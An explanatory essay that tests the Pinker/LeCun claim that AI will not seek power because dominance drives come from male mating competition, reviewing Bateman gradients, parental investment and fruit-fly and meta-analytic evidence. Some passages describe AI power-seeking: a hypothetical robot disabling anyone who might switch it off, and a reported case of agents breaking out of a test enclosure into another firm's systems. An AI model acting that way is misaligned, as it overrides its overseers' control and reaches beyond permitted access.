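# Sexual selection, reproductive skew and the origins of dominance seeking

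## The argument that power drives come from male competition

In the study of animal behaviour, dominance is priority over others in access to resources or in making decisions, gained or held by force, by threat or because others recognise that force is possible. A stag that keeps rivals away from a group of hinds is dominant, and so is a hen that feeds first because the rest of the flock has learned to step aside. Among mammals, the most conspicuous fights over rank are often between males, and the winner often gets a chance to mate. Charles Darwin based his theory of sexual selection partly on cases like these. Evolutionary psychologists have since asked how far the theory applies to people, and in particular whether the human desire for rank began as a way for men to get mates.

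The question now matters outside biology because some researchers fear that a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) would try to take control away from people. Critics, the best known of whom is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, reply that such fears mistake an ambition peculiar to male primates for a property of intelligence itself. On the simplest reading, a machine whose ancestors never competed for mates has no reason to seek power. This reply depends on a claim about evolution that can be tested.

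### Drives, means and selection

A *dominance drive* is a motive to outrank others for its own sake. A man who has one minds being second even when he loses nothing by it. *Power-seeking* is a wider term that covers acquiring resources, control or freedom of action, whether as an end or as a means. A surgeon who fights for control of a hospital's budget because she wants a second operating theatre is seeking power, but she may have no dominance drive and would happily leave the budget to a colleague who promised to build the theatre.

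Where a dominance drive exists, evolution is the obvious place to look for its origin. Natural selection, in the broad sense, is the spread of heritable traits whose bearers leave more offspring than others do. Sexual selection is the part of natural selection that arises from differences in success at obtaining mates or fertilisations. A stag's antlers, for example, do little for his survival but greatly improve his chances against other stags. A taste for rank could have spread in the same way if high-ranking males mated more, but it could also have spread because high-ranking animals of either sex ate better or lost fewer young. The claim that natural selection produced the drive is therefore weaker than the claim that competition among males for mates produced it, and writers on AI move from the first to the second too readily.

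An evolutionary cause is also different from a motive. Sugar tastes good to people because ancestors who liked ripe fruit took in more energy and left more descendants, but a child reaching for a sweet wants only the sweet. Similarly, a drive for rank may have evolved because rank once brought matings, even if a man who has that drive wants a promotion for its own sake and wants no children. Showing that ambitious people are not thinking about sex therefore does not refute a mating explanation of ambition, and finding one who is does not confirm it.

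### What Pinker claimed

Pinker (2015) wrote *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* for the website Edge, which had asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. He begins with the computational theory of mind, which holds that beliefs are a kind of information, thinking is a kind of computation and motivation is a kind of feedback and control. If thinking and motivation are different mechanisms, an engineer can build one without copying the human version of the other. Pinker observes that inventing the car did not require duplicating the horse, and that a device that drives a car or predicts an epidemic does not need to attract a mate or avoid rotten meat.

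He then asks why an intelligent system would want to disable the safeguards its builders gave it. People who imagine this, he says, project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". History includes despots and psychopathic killers, but he attributes them to natural selection shaping "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He finds it telling that so few technological prophets consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to kill innocents or rule civilisation.

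Pinker never says in the essay that males competing for mates produced the drive to dominate. He mentions attracting a mate only once, as something a self-driving car can do without. Readers have to infer the mating explanation, though the words "alpha-male", "testosterone" and "female" strongly suggest it. An alpha male is the top-ranking male of a group, and in many primates he has the best access to fertile females. Testosterone is a hormone that men have in far greater quantity than women, whatever its exact relation to rank-seeking. And the contrast with women makes little sense unless the drive belongs mainly to men. Selection could in principle have made men keener on dominance in another way, for instance if men did most of the fighting between groups. But sexual selection is the standard explanation for a sex difference of this kind, so it seems fair to read him as relying on it.

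Four years later, Pinker gave a different account in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. The chapter traces human goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources to natural selection, "an inherently competitive process". Pinker's own text doesn't mention men or hormones. The sentence about testosterone appears only in the editor's introduction, which quotes it from the earlier essay. The newer version is easier to defend, because every organism competes with others for something, but it helps his argument less. If competition in general produces a wish to dominate, mating is irrelevant, and so is the reassurance about female lines, because females are products of the same process.

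The dispute turned personal in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and accused him of spreading the idea that "we're only scared of AI because we're male". Pinker (2026) declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, said the charge puzzled him, and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander (2026) answered in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker (2026) replied at length in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. That same week, Michael Shermer (2026) hosted Pinker on a podcast, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, whose announced topics included whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

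### Elephants and orangutans

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, adds a step that Pinker left out. It compares intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but do not make it want to fight. Intelligence likewise helped our ancestors rise in rank and reproduce, and Zador and LeCun think people wrongly infer from this long association that anything intelligent must also be ambitious.

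Zador and LeCun then imagine how dominance seeking would look to a species descended from elephants or orangutans. They describe female Asian elephants as living in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate with receptive females. Orangutans live mostly alone; the females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

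Two species are a small sample, and the article reports no measurements of hormones or rank. The comparison is still useful, because male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent. If only the males fight for rank, intelligence cannot explain the difference. But the comparison cannot single out testosterone as the cause, since males also differ from females in size, social life and what they gain by winning.

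Sexual selection works through contests among members of the same species, which is why it could plausibly produce a motive to outrank one's own kind. A bull elephant that wins a mating takes it from another bull, and the species as a whole gains nothing. Zador and LeCun's Scientific American article therefore needs correcting where it says that intelligence emerged because it improved the "survival and propagation of the species".

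LeCun does not mention mating in his other statements. In the online argument that followed the article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described orangutans as non-social animals that show no domination behaviour. He later told Perrigo, a journalist at *Time*, that evolution had hardwired the drive to dominate into humans because they are a social species with a hierarchical organisation, and that orangutans lack it because it would be useless to them. At a conference in India in February 2026, he again said that the desire to dominate comes from our being "social animals who crave prestige", according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026).

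This is a different theory, and the animals in his own 2019 article count against it. Male orangutans that live alone still fight over females, though they have no hierarchy to climb. Female elephants, if the article describes them correctly, have a rich social life but no clear hierarchy. In both species, competition for mates predicts the pattern better than sociability does.

When LeCun brought up the orangutans, Perrigo replied that this was why humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. The reply reflects an ambiguity in the whole debate, because "dominant" can mean having control or having higher social rank. People who clear a forest for timber take control of it from the orangutans without trying to rank above them.

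### The argument in four premises

With the missing step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Competition among males for mates produced the human dominance drive.
2. That drive is separable from intelligence, so that a mind can have either without the other.
3. No such selection makes AI systems.
4. Nothing else would lead an AI system to seek power.

None of these writers states the argument in this form, and LeCun's social version would have to start differently. The form is useful because it separates two conclusions that are easy to confuse.

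The weak conclusion is that intelligence alone does not produce a drive for dominance. This follows from the separability of the two and does not depend on the biology of mating. Pinker comes close to stating it when he writes that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into ruthless megalomaniacs.

The strong conclusion is that without mating competition there is no power-seeking. This does not follow from the claims about human evolution, separability and how engineers make AI, even if all of them are true. Sparks from a railway may have caused a forest fire, but a forest with no railway can still burn. The strong conclusion also requires ruling out other sources of power-seeking, and only the fourth premise does that.

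The strong conclusion also confuses a drive to dominate with acquiring control as a means to some other goal. LeCun told his audience in India that machines "will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them". That may well be right about a dominance drive, but it doesn't cover a machine that acquires control as a means, such as the robot in Stuart Russell's 2019 reply to him, which disables anyone who might switch it off so that it can finish fetching the coffee. Pinker and LeCun answer that competent builders would test their systems and include safeguards. That may be a good answer, but it is about engineering, and evidence about primates has no bearing on it.

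The biology still has some indirect bearing on the strong conclusion. If animals sought power only where males compete for mates, that would be some reason to think such competition is the only source of power seeking. But if animals seek power in many other circumstances, a mind with no history of mating lacks one reason to seek it and may have others.

### Evidence that would count against each premise

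The claim that the human drive for power came from male competition for mates makes testable predictions. High rank should have brought men more children, mainly through extra mates, at least in the conditions under which the drive evolved. In species where females are the ones that compete for mates, females should be the more combative sex. Evidence that rank never increased the number of children men had would refute the claim. The existence of ambitious women would not refute it by itself, because men and women share nearly all their genes, and daughters can inherit a motive that selection favoured in fathers. Evidence that rank also helped women reproduce, through food or safety for their children, would be more damaging, since the drive would then have a second source unrelated to male competition. If the difference between the sexes vanished whenever upbringing and economic roles changed,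 that would be evidence against any evolved sex difference.

Separability looks by far the safest of the four premises. LeCun told Perrigo that he himself is good at solving problems but has no wish to be anyone's boss. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that the drive to dominate grows with intelligence across people or species, other things being equal, or that weakening the drive always damages the ability to reason. Perrigo objected that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. This objection doesn't refute separability, but it makes the premise less reassuring, because even if only a few minds among many want control, those few are the ones that matter.

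In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright discusses with Mounk why training a large language model, a program that learns from vast quantities of text, resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. That resemblance alone is not a counterexample, because the training would have to reward outranking others, as the selection that shaped men is said to have done. A training scheme would be a counterexample if it rewarded systems for beating rivals and left them still trying to do so where it no longer brought a reward. Language models might also pick up ambition by imitation, since they learn from human writing, which is full of ambitious men. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions the suggestion that models take ideas about seizing the world from the science fiction in their training data. If that happened, the premise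 about selection would still be true, but it would give no protection against AI that seeks power.

One good counterexample would refute the claim that only male competition leads to power-seeking. It could be an animal that seizes territory or control with no mating at stake, and sterile insect workers are a natural place to look. It could also be a machine that gathers access or resources to complete an ordinary task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on test problems in a closed environment broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the enclosures were leaky. He may be right about the enclosures, but if agents will break into another company's computers while doing what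 someone asked, they don't need a psychology shaped by male competition to do it, and this weakens the claim more than he acknowledges.

A break-in is far from a bid to rule, and one case gives little evidence of how often to expect others. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner (writing as turntrout) complained that nobody in the 2019 exchange had seen that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best policy, or one that it learns, given its environment and possible objectives.

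## How unequal parental investment makes one sex compete for mates

If competition among males for mates produced the human dominance drive, we need to explain why males compete for mates more than females do. Darwin described this pattern in many animals but had no general theory of it. Biologists have since built one that starts from the difference in size between eggs and sperm.

In most animals and plants, the sex cells, or gametes, come in two sizes. Biologists call this difference anisogamy and use it to define females as the sex that makes large gametes and males as the sex that makes small ones. Small gametes take little energy and material to make, so a male can make far more of them than a female can make eggs. A single vertebrate ejaculate often holds over a billion sperm. But each fertilisation takes one egg and one sperm. If ten eggs and ten thousand sperm meet in a rock pool,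 every egg may be fertilised, but at least 9,990 sperm must fail. A male with sperm to spare can therefore have more young by reaching more eggs, whereas finding more sperm does not give a female more young if all her eggs are already fertilised.

### Bateman's principles and their measures

The geneticist Angus Bateman drew three principles from breeding experiments with fruit flies in 1948. Males vary more than females in their number of offspring, they also vary more in their number of mates, and an extra mate increases a male's number of offspring more than a female's. Bateman thought the third principle explained why selection acts more strongly among males, and he attributed it to males producing more gametes.

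Each principle now has a measure. The opportunity for selection, *I*, is the variance in the number of young divided by the square of the mean, which allows a fair comparison between species with large and small broods. The opportunity for sexual selection, *Is*, is the same quantity for the number of mates. The Bateman gradient is the slope of the straight line that best fits the number of young plotted against the number of mates. Biologists often express the numbers of young and mates as multiples of their averages, which makes the slope a relative gradient. A relative gradient of 1 means that an individual with 10% more mates than average tends to have 10% more young than average. Multiplying the relative gradient by the square root of *Is* gives the Jones index, which is high only if mates are unequally shared and the number of mates affects the number of young.

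A small invented population shows how these measures work. Four of its five females have one mate each, the fifth has two, and every female raises four young. The five males have 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 mates and father 0, 0, 4, 6 and 10 young. Each sex therefore has a total of twenty young and six pairings, an average of four young and 1.2 mates. The males' squared deviations from the average of four young are 16, 16, 0, 4 and 36, which gives a variance of 14.4. Dividing this by 4² gives *I* = 0.90. The best-fitting line for the males rises by 3.24 young per mate. Multiplying this slope by the average number of mates, 1.2, and dividing by the average number of young, 4, gives a relative gradient of 0.97.

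| Measure | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection, *I* | 0.90 | 0 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection, *Is* | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Relative Bateman gradient | 0.97 | 0 |
| Jones index | 0.94 | 0 |

The females differ a little in their number of mates, but the one with two mates has no more young than the rest, so selection does not favour females with more mates, at least in this season.

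### Deriving the gradients from gamete numbers

Bateman explained the step from gamete numbers to gradients only in words, and Lehtonen (2022) first derived it mathematically in *Bateman gradients from first principles*. He began with a formula for how many fertilisations take place when given numbers of two kinds of gamete mix. The formula comes from the physics of cells meeting in water and treats both kinds alike. If gametes find each other easily, the number of fertilisations is close to the smaller of the two gamete numbers. If they rarely meet, it is close to the product of the two numbers and a small constant.

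In the simplest of his three models, males and females pair off and release their gametes into a nest, except for one mutant that can bring several partners to its nest. If each female has 10 eggs, each male has 10,000 sperm and fertilisation is efficient, a mutant female with three males has 10 eggs among 30,000 sperm and still gets 10 young. A mutant male with three females has 30 eggs to fertilise and fathers 30 young. The same equation gives both results, and the sexes differ only in the number of gametes they make. If fertilisation is very inefficient, tripling the number of partners nearly triples the young for either sex, so the two slopes become more similar, but the female slope never becomes the steeper one.

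Lehtonen then let several males and females spawn in the same place, so that the mutant's gametes had rivals. The male slope was still steeper, though the difference shrank as multiple mating became more common in the population. In his third model, fertilisation happens inside the female's body, and the slopes can reverse if sperm only modestly outnumber eggs and fertilisation is inefficient. Mating more often then raises the concentration of sperm around a female's eggs, whereas it only spreads a male's sperm more thinly.

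Henshaw, Jones and Schärer (2022), in *Anisogamy explains why males benefit more from additional matings*, doubt that this reversal matters much in nature, because animals with internal fertilisation are probably seldom so short of sperm. They also point out that in the models the mutant loses nothing by taking extra mates, fathers do not care for young, and the difference in gradients does not change how the rest of the population behaves. The derivation therefore shows which sex has more to gain from another mating, other things being equal, but not how hard that sex will compete.

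*Degree of anisogamy is unrelated to the intensity of sexual selection* used data for 64 species and found no relationship between the strength of sexual selection and how much eggs and sperm differ in size. The finding is compatible with Lehtonen's result. Once a male has enough sperm for all the eggs he can reach, making his sperm smaller and more numerous does not increase the value of a mate. Competition for mates therefore should not be expected to be fiercest where eggs and sperm differ most.

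### From gametes to parental care

The biologist Robert Trivers extended Bateman's reasoning from gametes to everything else a parent provides for its young. In *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, Trivers (1972) defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and reduces the parent's ability to invest in others. This definition measures investment by the loss to the parent's other offspring, including future ones, rather than by the energy used. A bird that drives a predator from its nest may use hardly any energy, but it has invested heavily if it ran a high risk of dying. Fighting a rival for a mate doesn't count, however exhausting it is, because it does nothing for the young.

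Every offspring has one mother and one father, so the two sexes produce the same total number of young. If females invest more in each offspring, that total depends on how much females can invest, which makes them the scarce resource. A male who invests little can father young with several females and leave most of the investment to them. Other males can do the same, so males compete for females.

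This reasoning applies to either sex. Trivers argued that if males invest about as much as females, reproductive success should vary about equally in both sexes, and that if males invest much more, females should compete for them, regardless of which sex makes the larger gametes. He cited phalaropes, wading birds whose males brood the eggs alone while the larger and brighter females fight over males. On this theory, selection should produce an "alpha-male psychology" in whichever sex invests less, provided that dominance is a good way to win mates.

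Later biologists restated the theory in terms of time, which is easier to measure than investment. An animal's potential reproductive rate is how fast it could produce young if it never had to wait for a mate. The operational sex ratio is the ratio of males to females among the animals ready to mate at a given moment, and it can be heavily skewed even in a population with equal numbers of adult males and females.

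In a hypothetical population of 100 females and 100 males, a female spends 20 days on her young after mating, while a male needs one day to recover. If a female who is ready again waits an average of five days for a mate, her whole cycle takes 25 days, and the population has four matings a day. At any moment, 80 females are busy with young and 20 are ready to mate, while four males are recovering and 96 are ready. Nearly five males are therefore available for every available female. With four matings a day among 96 available males, a male waits 24 days on average, so his cycle also takes 25 days even though he needs only one day to recover.

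A surplus of males ready to mate usually makes mating success more unequal, but it does not necessarily make each mating more valuable. *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection* describes an experiment that varied the sex ratio among fruit flies. Extra males increased the inequality in number of mates but did not change the Bateman gradient, which is the average gain in reproductive success from each additional mate.

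### The dispute over why females care

Trivers also gave two reasons, both later challenged, why females often do most of the caring after producing the larger egg. He argued that a mother who loses her young loses a larger investment than the father does, so selection acts more strongly against mothers who fail to finish raising their young. He added that a male who stays with one brood gives up chances to mate elsewhere.

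Kokko and Jennions (2008), in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*, repeat an old criticism that the argument that past investment commits a parent to further care commits the Concorde fallacy, the mistake of continuing to spend on a project, such as the airliner, because so much has already been spent. Selection should favour a parent that stays when staying will produce more descendants than leaving, whatever the parent has already invested. They borrow a thought experiment from the 1970s. A female is as closely related to a newborn full brother as to her own newborn child. If care would help both equally, she should be equally willing to look after either, even though she has invested nothing in the brother.

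A male's higher potential reproductive rate does not mean he can replace lost offspring sooner. In the imaginary population, a male who deserts joins 95 others and waits 24 days. In *Why do females care more than males?*, Queller (1997) built his model on the constraint that the total reproduction of males must equal that of females, known as the Fisher condition after the statistician Ronald Fisher. With equal numbers of adults, the average male therefore cannot reproduce faster than the average female. Kokko and Jennions conclude that if the sexes differ only in that males are short of mates, males have more reason to stay with their young, because their prospects elsewhere are worse. Producing eggs does change the mother's state, but mostly by draining her, which would make further care harder for her.

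In his other argument, about lost matings, Trivers assumes that a male facing many rivals will do best by competing harder. Kokko and Jennions object that he could instead guard the mate he has, grow larger testes, or help his young survive. Some males do these things, and leaving them out of the theory means assuming the outcome it was meant to explain.

The part of Trivers's argument that matters most for dominance survives. Kokko and Jennions call it incontrovertible that, where neither parent cares for the young and there are equal numbers of adult males and females, females' larger investment before mating strengthens sexual selection on males. They dispute his further step from there to maternal care. Their 2008 model predicted that scarce mates would push both sexes towards equal care, but Fromhage and Jennions (2016), in *Coevolution of parental investment and sexually selected traits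 drives sex-role divergence*, traced that prediction to a mistake in counting what parents lose by caring.

In the corrected model, selection determines only the total amount of care, and the two sexes can split it in any way. Even a slight difference in what each sex gains or loses by caring then shifts the work onto one of them. When females mate with several males, for example, a male who stays may be rearing another male's young, so selection shifts towards care by the mother alone. Strong sexual selection on males has the same effect, because males who have found one mate are more likely than others to find another. When Fromhage and Jennions let weapons, ornaments and searching evolve alongside care, small initial differences grew, much as Trivers had supposed.

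Differences in care between the sexes need not grow in the usual direction, toward more care by females. Long and Weissing (2023), in *Transient polymorphisms in parental care strategies drive divergence of sex roles*, simulated thousands of populations in which the sexes began identical. Care in both sexes first fell to a low level, because each parent did better if the other did the work. Both sexes then split into individuals that cared a lot and others that did not care at all, until eventually one sex provided the care and the other provided none. Females became the carers in about half the runs and males in the rest. A small head start for one sex usually grew but sometimes reversed.

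When Long and Weissing added mate choice to their model, the populations ended up either with caring mothers and choosy females or with caring fathers and no choice. The division of care came first and sexual selection followed. This supports Trivers's view that unequal investment leads to competition, but it makes it seem less likely that the usual division of labour necessarily follows from females producing eggs. Biologists have to find out which sex invests more and which competes in each species, including our own.

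### Why winning mates need not mean dominance

Even where males compete hard, the theory explains little about how they win mates. High variance among males may result from luck alone. In the small population above, *Is* for males was 0.94. If the females had drawn their mates by lot, *Is* would still have averaged 0.61, about two thirds as much, with no male better at competing than another. Measuring the Bateman gradient would not help to detect the difference either, because a male gains as many young from a mate won by lot as from one won in a fight.

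The gradient can also mislead because, as *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry* cautions, nearly all measured gradients are correlations. Large animals may both attract more mates and have more young for some other reason, and the slope will then exaggerate how much an additional mate increases the number of young.

Sexual selection would favour dominance if dominance were correlated with mating success. *No evidence of male-biased sexual selection in a snake* explains that the Jones index sets an upper limit on how strongly sexual selection can act on any trait. The index is the greatest distance, in standard deviations, that mating success could put between the average male and the average father, counting each father once for every offspring. The actual distance for a given trait is the index multiplied by the correlation between that trait and the number of mates,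 so it is zero when the two are uncorrelated, however unequal the mating. With an index of 0.94 and a correlation of 0.3 between rank and number of mates, the average father would stand about 0.28 standard deviations higher in rank than the average male.

Males are most likely to gain mates by force where a winner can keep other males away from females or from something females need. Elsewhere, males can compete by searching widely or displaying better. When females mate with several males, the males' sperm also compete to fertilise the eggs. Kvarnemo and Simmons (2013), in *Polyandry as a mediator of sexual selection before and after mating*, argue that multiple mating by females makes it harder for any male to monopolise them and favours males that put more into their ejaculates. A male with large testes may father many young even if he loses every fight.

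Caring for young can help a male win mates. In some fish, according to Kokko and Jennions, a male guarding eggs can keep attracting females, who sometimes prefer a male already looking after a brood. Kokko and Jennions also describe the white widow spider, whose males invest heavily in mating with a single female and often lose the tips of their copulatory organs in the process. They cite the explanation that males compete so intensely that each has little chance of finding a second mate and does better by securing his paternity with the first.

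## Measured selection on mating in males and females

Bateman based his three principles on a single fruit-fly experiment, and biologists have since found a serious flaw in the way he counted mates. But they have also run better experiments on the same species and measured the same quantities in dozens of others, so the evidence that sexual selection is stronger in males no longer depends on his experiment.

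### Bateman's experiment

Bateman had no DNA tests, so he used visible mutations to trace parentage. Each adult fly carried a mutation, such as curled wings or stubby bristles, that no other adult in its bottle had. The mutations were dominant, meaning that one copy was enough to change a fly's appearance, and each adult had one mutant copy and one normal copy. Bateman put three or five flies of each sex in a bottle and left them to mate for three or four days. He then removed them and examined their offspring as they emerged from their pupae.

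Bateman counted each adult's mates only from offspring that showed mutations from both parents. A young fly with curled wings and stubby bristles, for example, meant that the curly-winged adult had mated with the stubby-bristled one. In counting each adult's young, he included every offspring that showed its mutation, whether or not he could identify the other parent. Neither his paper nor his laboratory notes record any observation of the flies mating.

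Bateman plotted the number of young against the number of mates in one graph for his first four series of experiments and in another for the last two, because he thought the last two differed somewhat from the rest. Males with more mates had more young in both graphs. Females with more mates also had more young in the first four series, though they gained less than males. In the last two series, females gained nothing from a second mate, and this result became famous as Bateman's principle.

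### The missing double mutants

An adult with one mutant and one normal copy of a gene passes the mutation to half its young. If both parents carry a mutation, each in a different gene, a quarter of their young should inherit both. In *A Reappraisal of Bateman's Classic Study of Intrasexual Selection*, Snyder and Gowaty (2007) noticed that a table in Bateman's paper had too few of these double mutants, 86 among 459 offspring, or 18.7%. They called his approach groundbreaking but asked for it to be repeated with modern methods.

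Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2012), in *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study*, first repeated Bateman's experiment with his method and mutations to find out how often double mutants went missing. Their 46 populations produced 8,093 offspring.

| Mutations in the offspring | Expected share | Share in the 2012 repetition | Parents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's and father's | 25% | 15% | Both |
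| Mother's only | 25% | 26% | Mother |
| Father's only | 25% | 30% | Father |
| Neither | 25% | 29% | None |

The shortage probably arose because the mutations were severe. Seven of the ten that Bateman used kill a fly that inherits two copies, and flies that inherited two different mutations often died before they emerged as adults. Competition for mates cannot explain the shortage, because a male who mates with every female in the bottle still passes his mutation to only half of each brood. Gowaty and colleagues confirmed this by keeping some flies in pairs, with no rivals or choice of mate. Double mutants made up only 20.3% of the young in these pairs, and 16.5% in the populations with the same mutations.

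These deaths distorted the count of mates. Suppose a male fathers eight young with one female. Two should carry both parents' mutations, and two more should carry only his. If both double mutants die, Bateman's method counts two young and no mate for him. In the repetition, 43 males appeared to have no mates, but 15 of them together had 245 young that carried their mutations. Of the 21 females that appeared to have no mates, four together had 17 young that carried theirs. The other 28 males and 17 females had no identifiable young. More males than females may have failed to mate, but the counts are too unreliable to establish this. They also do not show that the sexes gain equally from mating, although the title of the 2012 paper might suggest it.

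### Bateman's notebooks and a better experiment

In 2011 the historian of science Thierry Hoquet found Bateman's handwritten notes in the John Innes Institute archive in Norwich. They cover 65 populations, including two that Bateman left out of his paper. In *Bateman's Data*, Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty (2020) compared each population with the proportions that Mendel's rules predict and discarded 27 that did not fit or came too close to failing. Most of the populations in the first four series passed. Every population in the sixth series failed, as did two in the fifth, so Bateman's famous result for females comes partly from the least reliable populations.

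Hoquet and colleagues then tested the remaining 38 populations one at a time. Variance in number of young differed significantly between males and females in four populations, and variance in number of mates differed significantly in one. The slope of young on mates did not differ significantly between the sexes in any population. Hoquet and colleagues concluded that Bateman's data do not support his principles.

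Their tests, however, had little chance of detecting a difference. With three flies of each sex, a standard two-sided test finds a difference significant at the 5% level only if the variance among males is at least 39 times the variance among females. With five of each sex, it must still be nearly ten times as large. Hoquet and colleagues concede that small samples may have hidden real differences, but they declined to combine the populations, partly because flies compete only with others in the same bottle. That is a good objection to treating all the flies as one population, as Bateman did, but it doesn't rule out counting the bottles in which males varied more than females, since each comparison would still be within a bottle. They rejected that test as well, because it assumes that the bottles are a random sample of populations in which the same process is at work. The notebooks therefore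 neither confirm nor refute Bateman's principles.

Davies, Janicke and Morrow (2023), in *Evidence for stronger sexual selection in males than in females*, redesigned Bateman's experiment. The flies whose success they measured carried no marker mutations, and the other flies in each group carried a gene for brown eyes that didn't cause the deaths that had spoiled Bateman's counts. Davies and colleagues also watched the matings instead of inferring them, and they counted all the offspring. Males varied more than females in number of mates and number of young, and their Bateman gradient was significantly steeper. But few females mated more than once, so the experiment gives better evidence about males than about what females gain from several mates.

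### Sixty-six species compared

Experiments on fruit flies leave open what happens in other animals. In *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom*, Janicke, Häderer and colleagues (2016) combined 72 studies that had measured both sexes, covering 66 species. They left out Bateman's results because of the doubts about his method.

| Measure | Comparisons | Average difference (positive if larger in males) | *P* |
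|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection, *I* | 81 | 0.432 | 0.022 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection, *Is* | 88 | 0.151 | 0.34 |
| Bateman gradient | 76 | 0.344 | 0.033 |

*P* is the probability of finding an average difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true average difference were zero. The differences in *I* and *Is* are on a logarithmic scale, so the difference of 0.432 means that the spread in number of young, relative to the average, was about 1.5 times as large in males as in females. Given the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.07 to 2.2 times. For the number of mates, the spread was only about 1.16 times as large in males, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in gradients is in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

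These differences are modest for a paper whose title claims confirmation across the animal kingdom. An additional mate was typically associated with a larger gain in young for males than for females, but the number of mates was not clearly more unequal among males. Janicke and colleagues warn against reading much into the second result, because biologists dispute how well *Is* measures sexual selection. The same doubt would apply if *Is* were clearly higher in males, because luck also raises it.

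The comparisons between males and females varied across species seven to eleven times as much as sampling error alone would produce. Parental care accounted for about 32% of the variation in the gradient difference, 20% for *I* and 15% for *Is*, and selection was more strongly biased towards males in species where only females care for the young. Trivers's theory predicts this pattern, though sexual selection may also influence which sex provides care. But in some species selection is stronger in males even though neither parent provides care, and in many others the sexes do not differ in the strength of sexual selection.

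The strength of sexual selection can also change within a species. *The effects of sexual selection on functional and molecular reproductive divergence* describes seed beetles from lines that evolved under either weak or strong sexual selection. Females mated once on average in the weak lines and about twice in the strong ones. The Jones index rose from 0.43 in the weak lines to 1.29 in the strong ones for males, and from about zero to 0.28 for females. Selection was stronger on males in both sets of lines, but selection on females in the strong lines was fairly close to selection on males in the weak ones.

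### Why females with more mates have more young

Females that mate with more males also tend to have more young, though the slope is steeper in males. *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry* combined 120 estimates of the female slope from 77 species, converted into correlations between number of mates and number of young. The average correlation was 0.38, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.61. It was still 0.33 among estimates that left out unmated females, so it is not due only to unmated females having no young.

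The correlation averaged 0.50 when researchers inferred mates from the offspring's genes, but 0.23 when they watched the animals mate. A genetic test detects a male only if he fathered at least one of the sampled young. A female with one offspring can therefore have only one recorded mate, while a female with twenty may have several, and this alone can produce a correlation. The meta-analysis found no sign that the problem was worse in species whose females have few young, but the lower figure is still the safer estimate.

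Even the lower figure is only a correlation, and large females often produce more eggs and attract more males, as Kokko and Jennions point out in *Is more always better when it comes to mating?* (2023). In a hypothetical species, small females lay 20 eggs and mate once, while large females lay 40 eggs and mate twice, and one mating provides enough sperm for either. The gradient is 20 young per additional mate, yet a large female kept away from her second male would still have 40 young. No female in this species needs to compete for males, and if mating is dangerous, the large females would do better to mate only once. Females do resist mating in some species, such as weevils, where they kick males to dislodge them.

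The meta-analysis also found steeper female gradients in species where more females have several mates, and it treats this as evidence that the benefits of multiple mating led females to mate more. Kokko and Jennions think the pattern could also arise if females in some species escape unwanted matings while those in others are under selection to mate more often. Experiments have shown that multiple mating can increase a female's reproductive success, and it may do so where males bring food to their mates. A positive gradient alone is not enough to identify the species in which females benefit this way.

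The same problem affects estimates for males. Sanghvi, Henshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing confounded Bateman gradients*, simulated males that mate with several females in turn. A male's number of young with each female is the number of usable sperm she keeps or the number of eggs she makes available to him, whichever is smaller. With values typical of chickens, a male starts with ten million sperm and transfers 30% of them to his first mate. Of these, 70% can fertilise an egg and she keeps half of those, which leaves about a million sperm for 12 or 13 eggs. More sperm would make no difference, but each additional egg would produce another chick. The gradient is therefore badly distorted if males with many mates also tend to get females with more eggs, but hardly affected if they have more sperm. With values typical of fruit flies, an average male's seventh mate keeps only about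 74 usable sperm for 100 eggs, so differences in sperm supply matter more.

Sanghvi and colleagues note that dominant males may mate with more fecund females as well as with more females. Rank would then increase a male's number of young in two ways, but the Bateman gradient would not separate them, so the whole gain would appear to come from the number of mates. The simulations concern males, but Sanghvi and colleagues say the principles also apply to females.

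One suggestion is to record the order of each animal's matings. If males that go on to have many mates father more young with their first mate than other males do, the number of mates cannot fully explain their success. Researchers can also correct for a third variable statistically, for instance by estimating the slope among females of equal fecundity. This correction is right if fecund females attract more males. But if food from males makes the females fecund, it removes a real benefit of mating.

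### Social selection, chance and the replies

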